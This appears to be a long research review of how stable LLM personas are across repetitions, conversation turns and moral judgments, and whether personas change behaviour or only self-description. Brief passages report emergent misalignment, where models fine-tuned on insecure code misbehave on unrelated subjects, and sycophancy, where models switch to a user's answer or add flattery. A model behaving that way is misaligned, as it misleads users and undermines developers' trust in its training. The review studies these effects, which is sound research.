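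A person going through a divorce would probably also report more worry and less interest in parties. If so, a model that answered exactly as before would be portraying the person poorly. A change in its answers is therefore not instability, as long as the change resembles a human one in direction and size and is the same each time.

Yu and colleagues conclude that models get the direction of human changes right but often overshoot their size by a factor of ten. Their tables don't settle whether this is true, because the coefficients don't match the shifts in points. Claude's coefficient for divorce is 0.071, close to the human 0.051, even though its neuroticism supposedly rose by more than 14 points. The conclusion may well be right anyway. If the human figures are in standard deviations, and we assume that one standard deviation of people's neuroticism scores is about 8 points, a human change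 of 0.1 is less than 1 point.

But the human studies measured lasting change in personality, while the prompt described the event as happening to the model at that moment. The prompt also included an instruction to become fully immersed in the situation, a warning that the place and the event might influence the model's reactions, and the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers. The first test included none of this, so the event alone may not have caused the whole shift. The result would fit concept-level matching, with the model answering as a divorced person in a novel would, but the instructions strongly encourage such answers.

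Psychologists distinguish a change in a group's average score from a change in how its members rank. Soldiers may all become more anxious before a battle while the calmest remains the calmest. One part of PTCBENCH allows a similar check. It gave GPT-4o-mini personas with each trait at a high, medium or low level. The extraverted personas started at 52.5 and lost 3.3 points in a divorce scenario, while the introverted ones started at 20.9 and gained 0.7. The gap between them shrank from about 32 points to 28. For neuroticism, it shrank from about 42 to 33. The personas still ranked in the same order by a wide margin, as a stable character requires.

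The scores of personas with an assigned level of extraversion also changed much less than the default persona's, which had fallen by 10.3 points. The extraverted personas' scores had plenty of room to fall, so the explicit description seems to have kept them stable. However, this is weaker evidence of a stable character because the questionnaire's statements partly restate the description.

A clearer failure appeared when Yu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini inside AutoGen and CAMEL, two frameworks for building agents. Conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several places in AutoGen, and typically by 4 to 6 in CAMEL. In their human comparison data, it was higher in all six places. Both frameworks used the same model and places, so neither explains why the drop was so much larger in AutoGen. Personality changes caused by the surrounding software show a kind of instability that changes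 caused by grief or job loss do not.

### Eighteen turns later

Persona drift occurs when a model gradually departs from its assigned role during a conversation. A 2024 study by Li and colleagues (not the group behind the HEXACO study) had Llama 2 70B talk to itself and found significant drift within eight rounds, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews the proposed causes. The persona description becomes a shrinking share of the context, so it may have less influence on the next token. Training that rewards agreeable answers may also pull an unusual character back towards the default.

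The second experiment in *Stable Personas* used the same models and ADHD personas, but each model talked for 18 turns with a partner who asked simple questions and offered no opinions. The researchers measured the persona after turns 6, 12 and 18. Self-reported scores hardly changed. The persona with strong symptoms scored 28.2 after turn 6 and 28.4 after turn 18, and the moderate one scored 16.8 both times. Observer ratings of the conversation fell from 17.5 to 14.0 for strong symptoms and from 13.2 to 10.8 for moderate ones.

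Both personas remained far from the default, which observers rated 1.4 at first and 1.8 later. The distance between each persona and the default shrank by about a quarter over twelve turns. However, the turn accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the variance in observer ratings, because the differences between personas were again much larger than the change over turns.

The true decline may be steeper than the drop in ratings, because each rating covered the whole conversation up to that point, and the last one still included the first six turns. If the observers in effect averaged over the text, a fall from 17.5 to 15.3 to 14.0 implies scores of about 17.5, 13.1 and 11.4 for the three blocks of six turns. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues give reasons why the decline may be less serious than it looks: the conversation may have moved to subjects where symptoms don't show, the bland partner gave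 the character little to react to, and the observers may have judged long texts differently. The three observers did agree less as the conversations got longer. The decline varied a good deal between models, with the strong-symptom persona losing 5.5 points in GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 in Claude.

When the model filled in the questionnaire after turn 18, it described itself just as it had after turn 6, despite the long conversation in between. Fading influence of the prompt therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The model could still draw on the description when a question called for it, but the description shaped less of what it said unprompted. This could happen if the persona were a stereotype tied to the prompt and other text competed with it. It could also happen if the character were stable and the small talk had moved on to topics such as lunch.

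In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), self-reports drifted as well. Models' Big Five scores moved away from those of the assigned persona and towards those of the same model with no persona. Their answers to questions written for the persona also got worse. The dialogues fitted easily within the models' context limits, so the models still had access to the persona description. The scores moved most in dialogues with a practical goal, where a model writes a lot of text unrelated to the persona's traits. This may explain the difference from *Stable Personas*, where the character described its own working day and so kept repeating its traits.

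The simulated patients in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* drifted the other way. Over nine exchanges of neutral dialogue, symptom scores rose in four of five models, whereas a pull towards a healthy default would have lowered them. This result better fits Shanahan and colleagues' account, in which the conversation extends the opening description. What the patient has already said about her worries gives the model more material for continuing the character.

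The default persona also shifts with the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used internal activations to measure how far three models moved from their usual assistant character in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three stayed near that character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved much further when a simulated user worked through emotional problems or asked about the model's own awareness. The number of turns is therefore a poor predictor of drift. These conversations are short by current standards. By comparison, *ContextEcho* (2026) tests for drift with a recorded coding session of 1,242 turns.

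A questionnaire works like a conversation when the model can see its earlier answers. *CAPE* (2025) treats each answer as a function of the current question and all previous questions and answers. In *Personality at Scale*, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues (2024) found that including this history made answers more variable, except in large models that received one question at a time. Papernotes likewise reports that the effects in the later study were opposite in large and small models. Consistency with a visible history would be weak evidence of a trait, because the model could be copying its last answer.

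### Why the studies disagree

Differences in how far apart the personas were explain much of the disagreement. The ADHD personas with strong symptoms and those with almost none were about thirteen standard deviations apart in self-reports, too far for ordinary noise to confuse them. Guerra-Solano and Li ranked personas that should have had nearly equal scores, so noise could decide the order. A persona can therefore be stable enough for the first comparison but not for the second. A reliability figure still depends on which personas were chosen, even when it combines several sources of variance.

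The studies also scored different outputs. A self-report mainly tests whether the model can still use its persona description to answer questions about itself, while a story or conversation tests whether the description affects what the model writes when it isn't asked about the persona. Accuracy on quiz questions tests neither. When observer ratings differ from self-reports, as they did after 18 turns, the persona will look stable in a study that uses only a questionnaire.

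The studies are also harder to compare because they used different models. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that larger models gave more reliable personality scores than smaller ones in the same family, and Tosato and colleagues found the same for the assistant persona in 2024. Guerra-Solano and Li's models had at most 14 billion parameters, while *Stable Personas* used some of the strongest models available in late 2025.

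The honest and dishonest personas in the HEXACO study are far apart, like the two ends of the ADHD scale. In GPT-4, they accepted such different shares of the sacrifices that only a drastic change of wording could reverse their order. The honest and default personas are probably much closer together, so a difference as small as the 1.8 points between two versions of the moderate ADHD prompt could matter when comparing them.

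## How much of a persona's moral judgment comes from the underlying model?

A persona may give the same answer every time because the model would have given that answer anyway. To attribute this consistency to the persona, an observer has to know how far the persona moves the model from its default, and studies seem to disagree about this. Some find that a model's values hardly change, whichever persona it plays. Others find that changing a single label in the prompt produces larger differences in the model's moral decisions than exist between the corresponding groups of people.

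### Six hundred strangers

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *When Prompting Fails to Sway*, gave randomly generated personas to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. A program picked each persona's age, sex, income, family, education, job, ethnic group, religion and country from lists. One persona was a 33-year-old Black Muslim man, born in Macao and living in Italy, who had the highest possible income, ran a farm and had only an early-childhood education. The models answered two questionnaires in character. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 questions about five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The other covers values such as security and independence.

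On a typical question, about 60 per cent of the personas chose the same answer out of six. With Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, over 90 per cent of personas strongly agreed that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do, but only about half strongly agreed that children need to learn respect for authority. Lee and colleagues call this persistence of answers across personas "inertia", and find it strongest for avoiding harm and fairness.

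They repeated the test with three separate sets of 200 personas, and the results for the sets correlated at about 0.99. They take this as a sign that the lean comes from the model, not the personas. But large random samples agree closely however much the personas affect the answers, just as two random samples of 200 people would. Suppose that personas' answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the average answers to different questions have a standard deviation of 0.8. An average over 200 personas then has a sampling variance of 1/200, or 0.005, and two sets should correlate at 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.005), or about 0.99.

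The 60 per cent figure is better evidence of inertia, but without human answers for comparison, it is hard to tell how much agreement is too much. Most people would presumably condemn hurting animals too. The personas also did not specify politics or personality traits, the attributes most obviously connected with moral views.

### Degrees of blame

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, included both. They selected 131 disputes that had split human readers on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged the disputes while playing 500 personas, each combining an age, gender, country, social class and political ideology with high or low levels of the Big Five traits. The models assigned blame on a scale from 1 (firmly on the author of the story) to 5 (on the other party), with 3 as neutral.

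In GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, every group of personas averaged below 3, leaning toward blaming the author. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most. Qwen3 was the exception and more often blamed the other party.

The order of the options affected the scores about as much as having a persona. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 with no persona and 2.72 with a sample of 100 personas, and reversing the order lowered the persona average to 2.59. In Llama 4 Maverick, reversing the order raised the average from 2.71 to 3.05, just above neutral, a level no group of personas had reached.

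These are averages over all the disputes. Personas did disagree about individual cases, and the second half of the study consists of debates between personas whose initial judgments conflicted. A persona could therefore change a verdict without changing the model's overall lean. Telling the model that it was one of the two parties had a much larger effect. GPT-4o averaged 3.30 as the author and 1.82 as the opponent. Unlike an age or a nationality, that role gives the character a stake in the answer.

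Politics mattered even less in *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which put the same 131 disputes to eight models, most of them fairly small, under 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each. Political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variance in the answers to a dispute. If ideology had four categories, as in Liu and colleagues' study, chance alone would explain about 0.26 per cent on average (3/1,143), so the true effect was close to zero. Yet the same personas closely followed their assigned personality levels on a Big Five questionnaire. In five of the eight models, personas assigned high and low levels of a trait scored more than seven standard deviations apart on average.

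The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues had about 65,000 judgments per model, enough to detect a small difference between group averages, but a real difference of that size can explain very little of the variation among single answers. A political label may also affect answers less when it is one of 26 attributes, including hobbies and physical appearance, than when it is one of a handful.

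Variety in a model's moral answers does not show that the personas are working. CoSER-Llama-8B, which had extra training on literary characters, gave the widest range of moral answers, but ideology explained only 0.3 per cent of the variance in those answers. Much of the variety may have been random.

### One label at a time

*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reported the largest effect of personas. The study gave Moral Machine cases to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 under seven pairs of contrasting personas. The personas in each pair differed in age, gender, culture, politics, education, religion or income.

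A persona's choices can be summarised as a list of preferences, such as how much more often it spares the larger group than the smaller one. The study measured the distance between the two personas in each pair and compared it with the distance between the corresponding groups of people in the original experiment. In its usual Euclidean form, such a distance is

d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

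where a₁, a₂ and so on are the preferences of one persona and b₁, b₂ and so on those of the other. Two personas that decide alike have a distance of 0.

The distance between the two political personas was 0.48 in GPT-4o, four times the 0.12 between people with different politics. It was 0.53 in Llama 2 and 0.81 in GPT-3.5. But GPT-4o's personas differed less than people did by age, gender or culture, so even this study does not show that personas generally exaggerate human differences. The Llama 2 figures are also shaky, because the model gave a valid answer only 6 to 7 per cent of the time as a religious or conservative persona.

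Politics probably dominated because ordinary text links moral positions to the words "conservative" and "liberal" far more strongly than to being a woman or being sixty. Earlier work by Simmons, which the study cites, found that models assigned an American political identity write text that reflects it. People with different politics mostly agree about whom a car should spare, which is why the human distance is so small. A model that answers as a typical conservative does in print will therefore overstate the difference. Concept-level matching predicts this, and it also fits the personas of Liu and colleagues, where conservatives stressed loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberals stressed care and fairness.

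Two personas can be far apart and still show inertia. If a Euclidean distance of 0.48 were spread evenly over the Moral Machine's nine preferences, each would differ by 0.48/√9, or 0.16. In people, the figure would be 0.04. One persona might then spare the larger group 60 percentage points more often than the smaller one, and its opposite 44 points more often. That gap is four times the human figure, but both personas would still prefer to save more lives.

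Averaging over random personas further hides such gaps, because a conservative persona and a liberal one can move the answer in opposite directions and leave the average at the default. Inertia is therefore most visible when personas combine random demographic details and the question concerns something the default persona has a strong view on, such as cruelty. Large shifts appear when a persona consists of little more than one morally loaded label and the researcher compares it with its opposite.

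### Robustness and susceptibility

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, a benchmark from November 2025, Costa, Alves and Vicente measure both how consistent a model's answers are within a persona and how much they change between personas. They gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire under 100 personas, asking each question ten times per persona in separate prompts. The models answered on a scale from 0 to 5.

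Robustness, R, is sameness within a persona. For each persona p and question q, let σ(p,q) be the standard deviation of the repeated answers. Then

R = 1 / (average of σ(p,q) over all personas and questions)

Susceptibility, S, is the spread between personas. Let μ(p,q) be a persona's average answer to a question, and let τ(q) be the standard deviation of these averages across personas. Then

S = average of τ(q) over all questions

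Suppose a model answers two questions three times each, as an army officer and as a poet.

| | How much does loyalty matter? | How much does suffering matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Poet | 2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5 |

Only the officer's answers about loyalty vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The average over the four cells is 0.25, so R = 1/0.25 = 4. On loyalty, the two personas average 4 and 2, each 1 point from their midpoint, so τ is 1. On suffering they average 4 and 5, so τ is 0.5. S is then (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. (The benchmark divides by one less than the number of runs for σ, but by the full number of personas for τ.)

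Real models score in this region, as a selection of the results shows. The last two columns follow from R and S.

| Model | R | S | Average variation between runs, in points (1/R) | Spread between personas relative to variation between runs (S × R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 8 |
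| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 2.3 |

Even in the least robust models, answers varied more than twice as much between personas as within a single persona. If nine of ten answers are the same and the tenth is one point off, the standard deviation is 0.32. DeepSeek V3's answers varied roughly as much as if this happened for every persona on every question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's as if it happened for one persona-question pair in 34.

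Susceptibility also varied by topic. In DeepSeek V3.1, S was 0.52 for care and 0.43 for fairness, while the overall S of 0.79 implies an average of about 1.0 for loyalty, authority and purity. This agrees with the inertia Lee and colleagues found, though part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since models without a persona already score above 4 out of 5 on care and fairness.

S can miss some of a model's resistance to a persona, because Costa and colleagues dropped a persona from a model's results if the model would not give a valid answer to even one question as that persona. Refusals to play an unpleasant persona are therefore not counted in S.

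### Family, size and training

Model family explained 96 per cent of the variance in robustness (on a logarithmic scale). Claude models were by far the most robust, Gemini and GPT models were in the middle, and Llama, DeepSeek and Grok models were the least robust. Model size had no systematic effect on robustness. Family had no statistically significant effect on susceptibility, and larger models seemed slightly more susceptible, though this result was uncertain. Costa and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the fine-tuning stage, and susceptibility mainly from pre-training, in which models learn from broadly similar text.

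The family result does not support so strong a conclusion. A company's models usually share pre-training data and methods as well as post-training, so either stage could cause a difference between families. It is also unclear whether susceptibility varies by family. Family accounted for 54 per cent of the variance in susceptibility, compared with about 36 per cent expected by chance for 15 models in six families, but 15 models are too few to tell whether the pattern is real.

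The formulas also partly explain why R has a thirtyfold range across the models while S has a narrow one. R is the reciprocal of a small number and has no upper limit, while S cannot exceed 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In points on that scale, the models differ by about 0.30 in their variation between runs and by 0.38 in their spread between personas.

Retraining a model is a more direct test. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on insecure code, which is known to make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, and fine-tuned control versions on secure code. Robustness fell by 75 per cent on average after the insecure code and by 60 per cent after the secure code. Post-training clearly can change robustness, but a large fall also followed training on harmless code, which has nothing to do with playing characters.

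That counts against Costa and colleagues' conjecture that Claude is robust because its training, in which the model criticises its own answers against written principles, gave it a better representation of how different people reason morally. A more ordinary possibility is that some models put nearly all the probability on one answer while others spread it across several. R also depends on temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

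Susceptibility also rose, by 70 per cent on average, after fine-tuning on insecure code, so later training can change it considerably. GPT-4o's share of answers at the very ends of the scale went from 19 to 73 per cent. Its personas differed more because their answers became cruder, not because it played them better. High susceptibility therefore shows that the persona description matters, but not that the character is believable.

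### Whose stability?

A model's default persona has a fairly stable moral profile. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek V3, to rate how wrong the conduct was in 90 short stories. They assigned no persona and repeated the test five times within five hours, reordering the stories each time.

The intraclass correlation between single runs ranged from 0.69 to 0.77 in five models and was 0.51 in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study also reports Cronbach's alphas from 0.84 to 0.94, which are higher because they describe the average of five runs. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to GPT-4's 0.77 gives 0.94, its reported alpha. Stability was high for stories about sanctity and much lower for loyalty, where Gemini scored only 0.05. Models rated most disloyal acts as only mildly wrong, and when stories receive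 similar ratings, small changes have a large effect on this kind of correlation.

All six models judged harm and unfairness more severely than breaches of loyalty, authority or sanctity. The prompt asked for answers that reflected "consistent" patterns of moral reasoning, and the researchers used only one wording, so the figures may overstate the models' consistency. The figures also measure only output, so they don't show whether the default persona has a distinct basis inside the network.

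A persona can show this stability even if the persona prompt has no effect. A model that ignored every persona description and always gave its default answers would have excellent robustness and zero susceptibility. ERNIE 4.0 came close to this, making nearly the same judgments with good and evil personas. A researcher who tested only an evil persona, and only for consistency, would have found it stable and missed how little the choice of persona mattered.

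Susceptibility identifies such a model, but it averages over many personas and questions. To judge one persona, a researcher has to compare its answers with the default persona's on the same question. Without a persona, Costa and colleagues' models averaged 4.11 for care and 2.55 for authority. One persona, which they singled out for its large effect, averaged 4.20 for care and 4.58 for authority. Its care score is so close to the default that it would look just as stable if the models had never read the description. Its authority score is two points above the default, so the description must have produced that difference, and consistency on authority is evidence of a stable persona.

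The same doubt applies to GPT-4's honest persona in the HEXACO study, because its steady answers may have been close to those GPT-4 gives by default. The dishonest persona is more informative. It kept accepting nearly every sacrifice, which GPT-4 would probably not have done if it had reverted to its default.

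## Does a persona change what a model does, or only how it describes itself?

Researchers usually check a persona prompt by giving the model a personality questionnaire. This check is partly circular, as in the HEXACO study, because some of the questionnaire's statements nearly repeat the prompt. ERNIE 4.0's cruel persona passed the check, yet the model's moral judgments barely changed. Better evidence comes from tasks that require the model to do something its prompt doesn't spell out. Some researchers have found that personas have large effects on such tasks, while others have found almost none.

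### Passing the test by matching words

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, built persona prompts from adjectives. The adjectives for high agreeableness include "cooperative", and the paper's example questionnaire statements include "I value cooperation over competition".

A crude program could cut the endings off words and look for matches between the prompt and the statement, answering 5 (very accurate) if it finds one and 3 if it doesn't. If the prompt is "You are extremely cooperative" and the statement also contains "cooperat", the program answers 5. It scores as highly agreeable on this item without using grammar, let alone anything like a trait.

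The opposite prompt is a slightly better test. The adjective for low agreeableness is "uncooperative", which contains the same stem, so the program would wrongly answer 5 again. One more rule, to answer 1 when "un" or "not" comes before the match, would fix this. The program would still fail on statements that share no word with the prompt, unless it had a list of related words, compiled by counting which words tend to occur together. Word-level matching with a few additions could therefore produce the usual result, though this doesn't show that language models work that way.

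Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a check of this kind in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*. They wrote prompts from descriptions of people who score high or low on each HEXACO trait, then gave three models the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. Prompts describing high scorers produced fairly high scores, and prompts describing low scorers produced scores near the minimum of 1. They concluded that the prompts had brought the models' behaviour into line with human traits, although at that point they had measured only self-ratings.

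### From adjectives to status updates

The strongest positive evidence comes from *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, which Serapio-García and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They first tested whether questionnaires measure anything coherent in a language model by giving 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 statements, and 11 tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity.

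Such an analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another. The researchers created 1,250 simulated respondents by combining 50 short self-descriptions (a typical line is "My favorite holiday is Halloween") with five ways of introducing a statement and five versions of the answer scale. They put each statement in a separate prompt, so a model could not copy its earlier answers.

They applied four standards from human testing. Reliability requires similar answers to statements about the same trait. Convergent validity requires the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait to correlate, and discriminant validity requires scores for different traits to correlate less. Criterion validity requires the scores to relate to other measures as they do in people. For example, more agreeable respondents should report less aggression.

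Models without fine-tuning failed. In Llama 2 7B, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait were practically uncorrelated, while in its fine-tuned chat version they correlated at 0.59. GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B did best, both at 0.90. GPT-4o's scores for different traits were less cleanly separated. Its correlations for the same trait exceeded those for different traits by 0.48 on average, which passes the researchers' threshold of 0.40. But this implies that different traits still correlated at about 0.42, ignoring sign, whereas the Big Five are only weakly related in people.

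The researchers then used 104 adjectives, with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely", to set each trait to one of nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models they tested, the questionnaire scores followed the prompted levels closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. Flan-PaLM 540B's typical score rose by 3.67 points out of a possible 4 between the lowest and highest levels. Setting all five traits at once was harder. When the prompt set all five to extremes, the smaller Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score rose only from 2.88 at the lowest agreeableness level to 3.52 at the highest.

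Because all this relies on questionnaires, the researchers also had four models write social media status updates under the same 2,250 persona prompts, and used an existing program to estimate personality from the text. The prompted levels correlated with these estimates at 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. The weakest single result was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM. The questionnaire scores correlated with the estimates at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for people.

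That comparison is biased in the models' favor. The prompts ran from one extreme of a trait to the other, and a wide range raises a correlation, as it did for GPT-4's conscientious personas. The same prompt also determined both scores. If questionnaire scores correlate with the prompted level at between 0.8 and 1, and text scores at 0.77 (the average over the four models), the two would correlate with each other at between 0.62 and 0.77 even if they had nothing in common except the prompt. The reported 0.67 lies in that range, though the match is rough because the researchers calculated 0.67 over all the prompts, including those that set a different trait. Questionnaire scores may therefore predict text scores only because both follow the prompt.

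Status updates are also close to self-description. When the prompt made Flan-PaLM extremely neurotic, the most common words in its updates included "stressed", "nervous" and "depressed", which resemble adjectives for high neuroticism such as "anxious" and "emotionally unstable". Like the stories in the HEXACO study, these posts take some invention, but writing them doesn't require the character to decide anything. In St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García says that the method can test how well an evaluation predicts behaviour in the real world. Testing this would require tasks in which the character has to make choices.

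### Agreeable in name

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used five such tasks, adapted from psychology. They used earlier research on people to predict how each Big Five trait and self-regulation (the ability to control oneself in pursuit of a goal) should affect behaviour. The table leaves out two links for which the human evidence was unclear.

| Task | Behaviour scored | Traits expected to increase it | Traits expected to reduce it |
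|---|---|---|---|
| A card game | Turning over more cards, any of which may end the game | Openness, extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Sorting words between two social groups | Giving one group the good words and the other the bad ones | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Factual questions | Being more confident than accurate | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
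| A second look at the same answers | Changing the confidence rating | Neuroticism | The other five |
| Moral dilemmas with a user's opinion | Switching to the user's answer | Extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, self-regulation | Openness |

In the first experiment, 12 fine-tuned models answered the questionnaires and did the tasks with their default personas. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the direction seen in humans, where chance would give 50. Qwen3 235B did best, with 82 per cent of all its links in the human direction, and was the only model clearly above chance. Yet the models' self-reports were orderly, because fine-tuning had made Big Five scores 40 per cent less variable and strengthened the connections between traits. The "illusion" in the title is that the models describe themselves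 in an orderly way, but the descriptions don't predict their behaviour.

The experiment was hard for any model to pass. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so the traits could vary only across 27 runs with different random choices, temperatures and default prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Human studies compare different people, and testing one person repeatedly would probably not show much of a link between extraversion and risk-taking either. No people did these versions of the tasks, so the links expected in humans came from other studies. The expected link between agreeableness and giving in to the user, for instance, rests partly on studies of how people present themselves in job interviews.

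The second experiment avoids the problem of too little variation by adding personas. One told the model that it was "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and another that it was "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented". Each came in three prompt styles with three sets of adjectives. The researchers then tried to work out from a model's scores whether it had received the persona or a default prompt, using logistic regression:

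log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + β × score

Here p is the probability that the model had the persona, and the score is measured in standard deviations. The full version also controls for the model, temperature and prompt variation. A β of 0 means that the score doesn't help predict whether the model had the persona. A β of 4 means that each additional standard deviation multiplies the odds that it did by e⁴, or about 55.

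The agreeable persona was easy to detect in self-rated agreeableness (β between 3.6 and 4.4), but its effect on giving in to the user was much smaller (β between −0.05 and 0.32). The disciplined persona likewise affected self-rated self-regulation (β between 2.2 and 2.9) much more than risk-taking (β between −0.14 and 0.20), where its effect was not significant in any prompt style.

The persona had a small effect on behaviour, but not in every prompt style. The highest value for giving in to the user, 0.32, was highly significant, and if the scores are roughly normal, it corresponds to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between the persona and the default. The abstract's "little or inconsistent effect" is therefore a fair description. The self-report and behavioural figures are not strictly comparable, because the self-report analysis included all six traits at once and the behavioural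 analysis included only a single task.

The choice of personas and tasks may explain much of the result. Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with the default, which is already agreeable, and did not test a disagreeable one. They also asked for the more ethical answer in the dilemma task, and a compassionate person has no obvious reason to change a moral judgment because a stranger disagrees.

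The card game is even less suited to its persona, because the prompt gives the values of all the cards and sets the goal of winning as many points as possible. Suppose that 29 good cards are worth 10 points each, and that each of 3 bad cards costs 50 points and ends the game. After k good cards, another card is worth turning over if (29 − k) × 10 is more than 3 × 50, which is true until k reaches 14. A disciplined, goal-oriented character should therefore stop after 14 good cards, but so should a reckless character that makes the same calculation. If the model already tries to maximize its points under the default persona, a prompt to be disciplined gives it no reason to play differently.

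### A choice that two characters can share

Choices in money games follow more directly from a character. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models play for €40. Proposers chose between an equal split and keeping €32, and responders decided whether to accept €8.

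The persona prompts described five levels of the Dark Factor, the tendency to put one's own interests first at other people's expense. The character at the lowest level prioritised fairness and cooperation, while the character at the highest ruthlessly pursued its own interests and might enjoy others' suffering.

Proposers made the fair offer 91 per cent of the time at the lowest level and 17 per cent at the highest, compared with 90 and 34 per cent in the human data. All 17 models became less fair as the level rose. In a smaller sample, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 chose the equal split every time at the two lowest levels and never at the other three. A persona can therefore change a model's decisions as well as its self-description, at least when the decision directly expresses the trait.

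The responders' choices changed less. Acceptance rose from 69 per cent at the lowest level to 92 per cent in the middle, then fell to 75 per cent at the highest. But the reasons the models gave changed steadily. The word "fairness" appeared in 89 per cent of justifications at the lowest level and 9 per cent at the highest, and Ferraz and colleagues report this kind of trend in both roles. They conclude that the responders complied with the persona in what they wrote, without a corresponding change in motivation.

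The game does not support quite so strong a conclusion, because opposite characters can have good reasons to accept. A ruthless player accepts because €8 is better than nothing, while a cooperative player may accept because a rejection would cost the other person €32. If both accept but give different reasons, each player's explanation is still consistent with their choice. The fall at the highest level may also be in character, since someone who enjoys others' suffering has a reason to reject, though Ferraz and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused the fall.

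The average also hides differences between models. The level of selfishness by itself explained only 4 per cent of the variation in responders' choices, compared with 37 per cent for proposers. But another 26 per cent came from the combination of level and model, meaning the same persona affected different models differently. Five models accepted every offer at every level, while Qwen2.5 accepted far fewer as the level rose. The persona therefore had some bearing on about 30 per cent of the variation among responders, still much less than among proposers.

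The responders are harder to compare with people because selfish people accept unfair offers more readily according to the paper's introduction, but less often according to its results.

In a further test with five models, the researchers spelled out what each character would think of an unfair offer. They told the selfish responder that taking €8 was "objectively better" than taking nothing, and the fair one that it felt compelled to respond to unfair treatment even at its own expense. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46. But the prompt now nearly contained the answer, so this test repeats the circular check with a choice instead of a rating.

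### Biased answers and artistic watches

Wang and colleagues' main experiment is less open to that objection, because the questions are not about the character. They gave their HEXACO personas 29,246 questions from a benchmark of social bias, in which the text never contains enough information for an answer. A story might mention an old and a young job applicant and then ask which of them was bad with computers. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. If a is the share of correct answers and b is the share of the remaining answers that follow the stereotype, then

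bias score = (1 − a) × (2b − 1)

A model that answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly and followed the stereotype in four fifths of the rest would score 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 per cent. The table gives the average scores for agreeableness, in per cent.

| | Low agreeableness | No persona | High agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.39 | 1.55 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.41 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
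| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.85 | −0.07 | −0.36 |

The disagreeable persona was the most biased in all three models, though the scores were small for a scale that runs from −100 to 100. In every model, the disagreeable prompt moved the score further from the default than the agreeable prompt did, and in Llama the agreeable prompt made almost no difference. If agreeable personas are generally this close to the default, Han and colleagues chose the end of the trait less likely to affect behaviour.

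Wang and colleagues also had the models continue sentences, and used automated tools to rate the text for toxicity and sentiment. They report that changing some traits, including agreeableness, can make the text more or less toxic, and that the improvement may come with unwanted flattery. They note that in people, agreeableness, openness and extraversion go with less prejudice. The models' bias scores follow the same pattern for agreeableness and extraversion but not for openness. The open persona was more biased than the closed one in GPT-4o mini (1.77 against 0.91) and in Llama (2.44 against 1.86). Many readers would expect an open-minded character to be less prejudiced, so concept-level matching doesn't explain this result very well either.

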